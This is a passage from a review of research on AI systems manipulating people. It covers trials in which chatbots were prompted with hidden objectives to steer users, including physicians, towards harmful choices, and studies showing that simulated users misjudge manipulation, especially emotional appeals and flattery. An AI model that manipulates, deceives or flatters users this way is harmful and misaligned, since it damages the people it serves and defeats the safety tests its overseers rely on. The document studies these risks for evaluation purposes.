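The same studies are the main evidence that propensity can rise without a matching rise in efficacy. In the policy conversations, a judge model found manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of the system's replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet the system flipped about 49 per cent of its opponents under explicit steering and 46 per cent under non-explicit steering, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. In finance and health, explicit steering worked better on some belief measures, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

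The researchers also measured how tactics correlated with changes in people's beliefs and actions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in both, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information correlated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish cause, because a system might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it works. The judge is also unreliable on difficult cases. It was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of borderline ones, and such errors tend to hide real correlations. The comparison between the two conditions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

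*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026) reports much the same result from a smaller trial. Its 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a fight with a close friend). Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, written into its prompt as a score: 100 points for getting the user to choose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics.

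According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the published version, the two biased advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (The Standard, 2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, overstates this as people choosing badly "five to eight times more often". In the 2025 version, 42.3 per cent of emotional decisions switched to a harmful option with the simpler biased adviser, compared with 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. That is about five times the odds but only a little over three times the rate.

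Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it did make people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 per cent of those whose adviser used tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose adviser had only the objective. Most people still called their adviser helpful, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would probably miss the problem. In the financial scenarios, 97.5 per cent called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8 per cent for the adviser with only the objective and 78.9 per cent for the one with tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 87.2, 86.5 and 75.6 per cent.

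Expertise may not protect people much either. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians work through anonymised cases from their own field, neurocritical care, with an AI assistant. When the researchers instructed the assistant to steer them towards harmful choices, the physicians made those choices at 49 per cent of the targeted decision points, compared with 2 per cent with an honest assistant. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the manipulative assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant.

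Warnings about a conflict of interest can also fail. Economists at the University of Bayreuth (2026) had 3,700 people choose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which always paid more. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 per cent, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). Telling people that the bank stood to gain made no difference.

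### Persuasion, information and attachment

The biggest trials measured persuasion in general, whether fair or unfair. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and a better prompt increased it by up to 27 per cent. Making the model larger or giving it personal details about the listener mattered less. The models that supplied the most information were the most persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

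The UK AI Security Institute then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants discussed a UK policy with a persuader by text message, while a control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table gives belief change in points relative to that group.

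| Persuader | Belief change in points |
|---|---|
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that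 the persuader had lied. This result is hard to simulate because a language model playing the listener has read far more than most people and may reject false claims that they would miss.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

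Another trial from the Institute comes closer to measuring a preference shift. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues studied 3,532 people for up to four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to different strengths. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first and then less over time, but they grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. A simulated user with a single satisfaction score could not reproduce this result, because people's enjoyment fell while their desire for companionship grew.

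### What a human trial can miss

Random assignment gives these trials good internal validity. Their external validity is weaker, for reasons that would count against a simulation too.

Participants are paid for their attention, whereas a real customer who dislikes a sales pitch can close the window. Conversations in the Institute's policy experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Sabour and colleagues required ten turns. Chen criticised simulated customers for resisting less than real ones, and a paid participant who must complete a minimum number of turns has much the same defect.

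Most trials also end within an hour, and the effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A simulator that matches the scores taken straight after a conversation could therefore overstate the lasting effect by a factor of seven. On the other hand, these participants had only brief exposure to persuasion on an issue, while someone who uses an assistant every day might hear the same case repeatedly.

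Trials with real people keep the stakes low for ethical reasons. Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so nobody in their studies could lose more than a small bonus. Low stakes may exaggerate the measured effect of manipulation. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people asked for AI advice less often and followed it less when the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes. Other precautions lower the estimate. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, who are some of the people a developer should worry about most.

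Belief scores are also self-reports, and participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but a weaker one for the other 11 points, which could be real changes of mind that faded or agreement that was never sincere. Most trials also ask for a rating only before and after the conversation, although one data set, PersuasionTrace, tracks people's beliefs during it.

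Actions are a useful check, and they often change less than beliefs. In the DeepMind studies, no odds ratio for an action exceeded 1.52, while those for beliefs reached 4.76. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model arguing for the theory raised belief substantially but had little effect on the mock social media posts they then wrote. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people judged AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, yet gave about the same amount to charity whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. The Institute's AI did raise donations, perhaps because it was instructed to do so using facts about what a gift achieves.

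### Whether the effect appears outside the laboratory

Laboratory effects shrink outside the laboratory, which would explain why opinion has not visibly shifted even though a short chat can move people by 13 points and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of its own studies, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuader has to reach people before it can influence them, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot. If one person in a hundred has such a conversation, a 13-point effect moves average opinion by 0.13 points, and by less once the effect has faded.

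This is a strong objection to using the trial results to forecast effects on a whole population. It is weaker for an assistant that people already consult, since they start the conversation themselves and want an answer. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study came to choose a book, and most chose a sponsored one. The lack of a visible, sudden shift in people's views also proves little. Most assistants have no instruction to push one side of an issue, and if one did shift its users' views, researchers could detect this only by comparing those users with similar people who had not used it.

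The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists several reported cases of AI being used to influence people, including extremist groups that use it to scale up recruitment, but notes that these cases do not show how effective the influence is. So the size of the effect in ordinary use is still largely unknown, and it probably differs a great deal between a stranger's political message and a trusted adviser's recommendation.

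### Why testers turn to simulation

More human trials could fill some of these gaps only slowly, or not at all. No ethics board would let a researcher test how many vulnerable people a system can talk into a destructive habit. A follow-up after ten months comes long after the developer has to decide whether to release the model, and by then a newer model may have replaced it. DeepMind needed 10,101 people to test one model in three subject areas, and would need a new sample for each new model.

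Akbulut and colleagues also simulated participants in the policy conversations by having a language model play personas with varying expertise and resistance. Simulation let them collect many more dialogues than they could have with people, and let the tested system behave more aggressively than would have been acceptable with a real person.

With simulated participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, compared with 30.3 and 8.8 per cent with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increase to simulated participants behaving differently from real ones in conversation. The simulation ranked the two conditions correctly, but its rates were more than double those measured with real people.

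## How well language models reproduce the results of surveys and experiments

Google DeepMind compared its simulated participants with real ones in only one subject area. Social scientists have made the comparison much more widely by rerunning hundreds of published surveys and experiments with language models in place of human participants. Few of these studies concern manipulation, and most end with a single answer on a questionnaire. They are still a useful check, because a simulator that gets these answers wrong is unlikely to predict what someone would believe after ten minutes of pressure from a chatbot.

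### How researchers rerun a study

Suppose researchers showed half the participants in an experiment a message about flu vaccination, showed the other half nothing, and asked everyone how likely they were to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100. To rerun the experiment with a language model, a researcher writes a prompt that describes one participant (say, a 52-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who left school at 18), adds the message if she is in the group that saw it, and asks the same question. The model replies with a number. The researcher repeats this for several hundred descriptions that together resemble the population. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the simulated effect of the message, which the researcher can compare with the effect on real people.

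Descriptions like this one are called demographic personas. Most studies use little else, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). A "digital twin" imitates one particular person, so it contains far more information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions, and put the answers into the prompt.

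Another method changes the model instead of the prompt. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the data cover more than 60,000 participants, 160 experiments and 10 million choices.

### The favourable results

The best-known favourable result comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 answered as the participants, and the 476 simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

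*Nature* published an updated version in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower for a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments for the same problem side by side. GPT-4 still did about as well there as the pooled forecasts of experts. Comparing several AI systems for the same kind of influence is much like running a megastudy, so the lower correlation is probably more relevant.

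People don't answer a long survey the same way twice, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and the twin matches 68 per cent of the original ones, the twin scores 68/80, or 85 per cent. The twins averaged 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

Toubia and colleagues got a similar figure. Their twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent of the people's own consistency of 81.7 per cent. However, random guessing was 59.2 per cent accurate, because many questions had only two possible answers and a near miss on a scale earned partial credit. The twins therefore covered 12.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between guessing and the people's own consistency, or about 56 per cent.

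### A high correlation with effects twice too large

Hewitt and colleagues' simulated effects were too large, at around twice the real ones according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Simulated effects can be this inflated and still have a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The table shows this with an invented example in which five chatbots each try to change people's minds, and gives the average belief change in points.

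| Chatbot | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 11 |
| E | 10 | 24 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, even though the real average is 6 points and the simulated average is 12. Correlation depends only on whether larger numbers in one column go with larger numbers in the other, so doubling a whole column leaves it unchanged. The ranking is also fairly good, with E first in both columns and eight of the ten pairs in the right order. But if the developer rejected any chatbot that moves beliefs by 9 points or more, it would reject only E based on the human results, and C, D and E based on the simulated ones.

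Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, use a stricter measure, which multiplies the correlation r by a penalty for being on the wrong scale:

r × 2σ<sub>s</sub>σ<sub>h</sub> / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>h</sub>² + (μ<sub>s</sub> − μ<sub>h</sub>)²)

Here μ is the average of a column, σ is its standard deviation (how widely its numbers spread), and s and h stand for simulated and human. In the example the penalty is 0.43, which lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.36. Halving every simulated number would raise the score to 0.84, but a researcher would need the human results to know to do that.

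A simulator that exaggerates every system's effect by about the same factor still ranks the systems correctly. But the factor may differ between systems, for instance if falsehoods that persuade people don't persuade the simulator, so that it underrates a chatbot that relies on them.

Liu and colleagues found that the main weakness was in ranking effects by size. They reran 12 classic studies, on subjects such as biased judgement, bargaining and group behaviour, with ten language models. Each model took part in four ways: with no persona, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details, and with a full life story. The best score on the strict measure was 0.265, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the plain instruction to act as a participant. An ideal repetition with new human participants would score about 0.93. Haiku's effects were on roughly the right scale (its penalty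 was only 0.90), but effects that were large in people were often small in the simulation. No combination of model and persona had a correlation above 0.31.

It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.31 and 0.85 comes from the kind of study. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments are surveys in which people respond to written material, which probably suit a language model better than bargaining games do. Twelve studies is also a small sample, although leaving out any one barely changed the overall score. Many of the ten models were small or cheap, but the larger ones were no more accurate. Adding demographic details made the results of nine of the ten models more likely to match people's on whether an effect existed, but adding a life story brought no consistent further gain. A ranking based on simulated reactions is therefore believable for material much like the surveys where the method has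 worked, and doubtful elsewhere.

### Effects that people do not show

A manipulation test also needs simulated people who don't respond to manipulation when real people wouldn't. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) reports that the models reproduced between 73 and 81 per cent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions. An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on something else, for example if flattery worked better on lonely people than on others.

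Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the simulations also gave statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. The 81 and 83 per cent figures are both maximums and may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even so, if a simulator reports an effect for 81 of 100 treatments that work and 83 of 100 that don't, a tester can't use its reports to tell the two kinds apart, and a harmless chatbot tested on it would probably look persuasive.

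One likely cause is that simulated participants resemble each other too closely. A difference between two groups counts as significant if it is large compared with the variation among individuals. Suppose the averages of two groups of 200 people differ by 1 point. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference is half its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and is not significant. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same difference is twice its standard error and just passes the usual test for significance. Researchers also often divide an effect by the standard deviation, which makes the second effect four times as large as the first.

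### The large test of digital twins

Digital twins ought to be more varied, since each is based on a different person's answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test so far. Peng and colleagues invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and put the same questions to the twins. They simulated the twins with GPT-4.1, giving it different amounts of information about the person. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the simulated one, with the gap divided by the range of the scale.

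| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Simulated answers based on two and a half hours of questions about a person were not significantly more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts. The extra information did help predict who would answer higher than whom, but the correlation was a weak 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none raised the correlation above 0.23. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT, perhaps because Centaur derives from an older Llama model or because the questions were formatted differently from its training data.

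Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across one person's answers to different questions. A twin can score well on that measure by knowing that nearly everyone trusts nurses more than car dealers. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for one question, which shows whether the twin captures how a person differs from others. They also note that Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

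The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no persona (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252). The twins' average answers also differed from the people's, typically by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would produce about the same error.

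The errors were also systematic, because in both studies the twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they simulated. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of Toubia and colleagues' twins correctly answered 54. The question was meant to show that people's guesses drift towards a number they have just seen, but twins that knew the answer didn't need to guess. About 45 per cent of the people, compared with 4 per cent of the twins, refused a vaccine that was risky but less dangerous than the disease. The twins also showed the reverse of the sunk-cost fallacy, which is the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it.

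Manipulative systems often exploit errors like these. An assistant that reminds a customer how much they have already spent might fail to influence such a twin but succeed with the person the twin imitates. Peng and colleagues also found that twins considered targeted online advertising less intrusive than people did. So a simulated user can overreact to treatments in general and still be too hard to manipulate with a particular tactic, and no single correction factor would fix both errors.

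### Memorised studies

Language models may have memorized some of the results they reproduce. Famous experiments are described in textbooks and on thousands of web pages, and a model trained on these texts can give the expected answers without being able to predict how people behave. Peng and colleagues tested this with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known version of the experiment but none in a new version.

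*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a related failure. When slight changes in wording greatly changed the meaning of test items, the answers from language models, including Centaur, diverged noticeably from people's. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur as able to simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and the answers of a model with that ability should have changed with the meaning as people's did.

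Memory is not the whole explanation, however. GPT-4 also predicted the results of unpublished experiments well, and those results could not have been in its training data. In Liu and colleagues' test, most models could identify the classic studies but still failed to reproduce them, and rewording or anonymising the material changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. Recognising an effect is evidently not enough for a model to produce several hundred varied answers that average out to an effect of the right size.

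Published results are also an imperfect standard for judging simulations. When a project repeated 164 published studies with real people or new data, about half the findings held up, and the effects were often weaker, according to Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*. That rate is well below the 81 per cent that language models reached in Cui and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose because the two sets of studies differ, but it suggests that simulated participants may match published results more closely than real people do. The safest check is a human study that is newer than the model's training data and tests a tactic nobody has written about.

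### People whom the simulator represents badly

Manipulation tests depend heavily on a minority of users, such as the 2 per cent of users who could be gamed in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and simulators tend to be least reliable for minorities.

Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. They were less accurate on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable, such as a tester might ask about loneliness or debt. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were somewhat better for white and Republican samples. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that predictions of field experiments, which take place in people's ordinary lives, were worse for studies about gender and studies outside the West. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*,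 Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a 78 per cent success rate over 276 such experiments, but found those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas especially difficult to predict.

Hewitt and colleagues' method predicted the average effect well but predicted poorly how an effect would differ by gender or ethnicity. A tester needs to know this kind of difference to find out whether a sales assistant has more influence over customers who are short of money. Suppose the simulator puts the effect 4 points too low for these customers and 4 points too high for an equal number of better-off ones. The average is then right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 8 points. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman gives this as a general reason why a small average error doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion.

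The lack of variety is a further problem because the most vulnerable users are at the extreme of the range. Suppose the effects of a conversation are normally distributed, with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 15. About 48 in 1,000 people would then move by 30 points or more. If the simulator gets the average right but halves the standard deviation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated people would move that far, and the developer would miss almost everyone who is strongly affected.

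Testers can write vulnerability into the persona, as Williams and colleagues did, but the model may then portray a stereotype of a vulnerable person. Peng and colleagues found that even digital twins built from 500 of a person's answers stayed close to what demographics alone would suggest, and a persona described only as "lonely and in debt" gives the model much less information. Such a persona can still be a useful probe, but its reported change of belief is much weaker evidence of how a real person would respond. Checking it would require results from real people in the same situation, and trials such as the one by Sabour and colleagues exclude many of them.

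## Whether language models change their minds as people do

Giving a language model a questionnaire once cannot show whether it changes its mind when a real person would. In 2026 several research groups compared models with people who had read the same arguments or seen the same opinions.

### Which arguments persuade

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's view, the poster answers it with a Δ, so the forum records which arguments each poster says persuaded them.

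Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a Δ, and it had done so without further discussion. They showed each reply separately to eight language models, told each model that it had written the original post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

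They measured agreement with the posters by Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so tossing a coin would match the posters 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, matched them 58.9 per cent of the time, for a score of (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

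The models made similar numbers of mistakes, but of different kinds. GLM-4.7 rejected 62 per cent of the replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 75 per cent of the replies that had failed. Overall, GLM accepted about a third of the arguments and Gemini about 80 per cent of the same set. A developer could therefore make a system look weak or dangerously persuasive just by changing the model that plays the user.

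Some of the disagreement with the posters was probably unavoidable, because a post reveals little about its writer and the models had no other information. Some replies counted as failures may also have changed the poster's mind later, after more discussion. The study does not report how well a human stranger would do at the same task, so 0.178 may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. It is still far too low to justify relying on a model's verdict about a single argument.

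Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. However, replies that introduced words not found in the post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Confident wording made replies more persuasive only to people, and words such as "we" and "our" made them less persuasive only to models. A system trained to persuade simulated users might therefore learn to stick to the user's vocabulary, which could make it less persuasive to real users.

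### The importance of a real starting opinion

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulations of the same people. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated statements about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They read three Reddit comments on each subject, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six language models then simulated every participant, using a prompt that gave the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the subject and starting rating, along with the same three comments.

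For five of the six models, the simulated final ratings were not significantly higher or lower than the real ones on average. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose average was off by 0.12 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference, 0.01 points, yet its rating for any one person was typically wrong by 0.82 points on a scale spanning 4 points. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was typically wrong by 0.64. Much of this accuracy probably came from the starting rating, since many people gave the same rating again.

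The researchers then withheld the starting ratings and had the models generate them from the rest of the persona. All six models produced too few strong opinions, and the final ratings they based on these generated starting ratings differed significantly from people's.

Demographic and personality details did not make up for the missing opinion. Removing them from the prompt made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers tried, and most of these traits barely predicted how people's own opinions changed. But agreeableness did predict change in the simulations with Claude Opus 4.6, as did ethnicity and education with GPT-5.2. A tester who used such a simulator to look for vulnerable groups could find a difference in susceptibility that real people do not show.

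The models also failed to identify which comments people found persuasive. The rank correlation between a simulated person's ordering and the real person's was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, no better than a random ordering. Each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was playing, while real people disagreed about which comments were persuasive.

A tester can cheaply give the simulator realistic starting beliefs by surveying real people and putting their opinions into the prompts. But in a ten-turn conversation, the simulator begins the second turn from a belief it generated in the first, and Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up this way. Moore and colleagues, who tracked beliefs during conversations, also found that plainly prompted models did not reproduce how people's beliefs changed.

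### Conformity to other people's opinions

In a social-network experiment, people rated political statements from 0 to 4, saw how others had rated them and could then revise their own ratings. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve openly available models. Each model played 341 of the participants over three rounds, which gave 1,023 comparisons. The personas included demographic details and personality scores but not the participants' real starting opinions, so each model revised a rating it had generated itself.

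To measure social influence, the researchers correlated the gap between a person's starting rating and the average rating of the others they saw with how far the person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for eleven of the twelve models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. The remaining model, Qwen3 4B, showed almost no influence (−0.02).

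The simulated participants were mostly more conformist than the real ones, but their unrealistic starting points may be part of the reason. Someone who starts far from everybody else has more room to move towards them. People's starting ratings averaged about 2.3, while the models' averages ranged from 0.9 to 3.1. The models that reason before they answer mostly disagreed strongly with the statements, perhaps because two thirds of the statements were false and these models could identify them as false. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since the models had to explain "your update" in a sentence or two, as if a change were expected.

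### Shifts that look both too large and too small

Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, ran 1,080 structured dialogues between simulated people with different personalities, and found larger belief shifts than in human baselines. This fits Proma and colleagues' result but seems to conflict with the small steps that Pohl and colleagues observed. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

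| Study | Starting belief | Question for the model | Outcome measure | Simulated people compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, model as poster | The person's own post | Has this reply changed your view? | Yes or no | Four models too easily persuaded, three too resistant, one balanced |
| Chen and colleagues, model as observer | The person's own post | Has this reply changed the poster's view? | Yes or no | All eight too resistant |
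| Pohl and colleagues | The person's own rating | What would this person's rating be now? | Five-point rating | Moved more often, but in smaller steps |
| Proma and colleagues | A rating the model generated | How do you rate it, given others' opinions? | Correlation with others' opinions | Eleven of twelve models more conformist |

Part of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. Suppose that seven of ten real people keep their opinion and three move by 2 points, while three of ten simulated people keep theirs and seven move by 1 point. The simulated people changed their minds more than twice as often, and their average shift was larger (0.7 points against 0.6), but none moved as far as the real people who changed their minds. Pohl and colleagues found a similar pattern. Shifts were slightly larger on average in the models than in people, and their size varied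 less. A tester who relied on the models would slightly overestimate the effect by reporting the average shift, and underestimate it by counting drastic changes of opinion.

How easily a simulated person is persuaded also depends partly on the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge as outside observers, the share of arguments that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted fell from about 80 to 20 per cent. It made slightly more errors than before, and most were now rejections of arguments that had worked. The researchers suggest that a model tends to agree with an argument that addresses it directly, as chatbots often agree with their users, and otherwise defaults to predicting no change. A count of persuaded users therefore means little without the prompt that produced it.

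The length of the exchange may explain some of the rest. Pohl and colleagues' simulated participants revised their opinions once. If a simulated person changes its opinion slightly at every turn of a dialogue, while a real person usually doesn't, the small changes can add up to an exaggerated shift by the end.

### Users who know too much

During a conversation, people also show that an argument isn't working by objecting to it. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined this in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated, had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, write the user's next message, and compared it with the real one. The main comparison covered 1,777 conversations. The table gives the percentage of messages in which the user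 disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

| Assistant's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorses the user's opinion, correctly | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorses the user's opinion, incorrectly | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while the simulated users objected mainly when it was wrong, even if it agreed with them. In one conversation, the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained what was wrong with it.

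A test with this simulator would probably underestimate the harm that flattery can do. If an assistant told users that their mistaken beliefs were right, simulated users would object more than half the time, but real users only about one time in eight. Huang told the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew. In a smaller set of conversations, this reduced the share of incorrect endorsements it objected to from 57 to 41 per cent, but hardly affected its objections to incorrect challenges.

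The result varies between simulators. In 200 of the conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were similar to real users in how much more they objected to challenges than to endorsements, but they objected to challenges at least twice as often. Language models also did all the labelling, including deciding whether the assistant was correct. When Huang used two other judges, one judge's labels showed almost no difference between GPT-6 Luna's and real users' responses to disagreement.

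### Why a weak response to emotion matters

Chen and colleagues had another model label each ChangeMyView reply as appealing to reason, emotion or credibility, such as personal experience or an expert's authority. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7 per cent of the posters they addressed, but only 24.3 per cent of the simulated posters, averaged over the eight models. There were only about 60 such replies, so the human figure could easily be a dozen points too high or too low, though even the lower figure would exceed the models' average.

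A simulator that responds too weakly to emotional appeals can still be used to test how well a system argues for a policy, because ordinary persuasion depends mostly on reasons and evidence. Manipulation often relies on emotion instead. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes emotional appeals as influencing judgement without requiring deep logical scrutiny. In a manipulation test, the same simulator is least accurate about the behaviour the test is meant to detect, and its errors make the tested system look safer than it is.

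Suppose two AI sales assistants each move real customers by 10 points, one by explaining the terms of an offer and the other by frightening them. If a simulator responds normally to the explanation but underreacts to fear by the proportion Chen and colleagues found, the test will show 10 points for the first assistant and about 6 for the second. A developer who wanted the less influential assistant would choose the one that frightens people.

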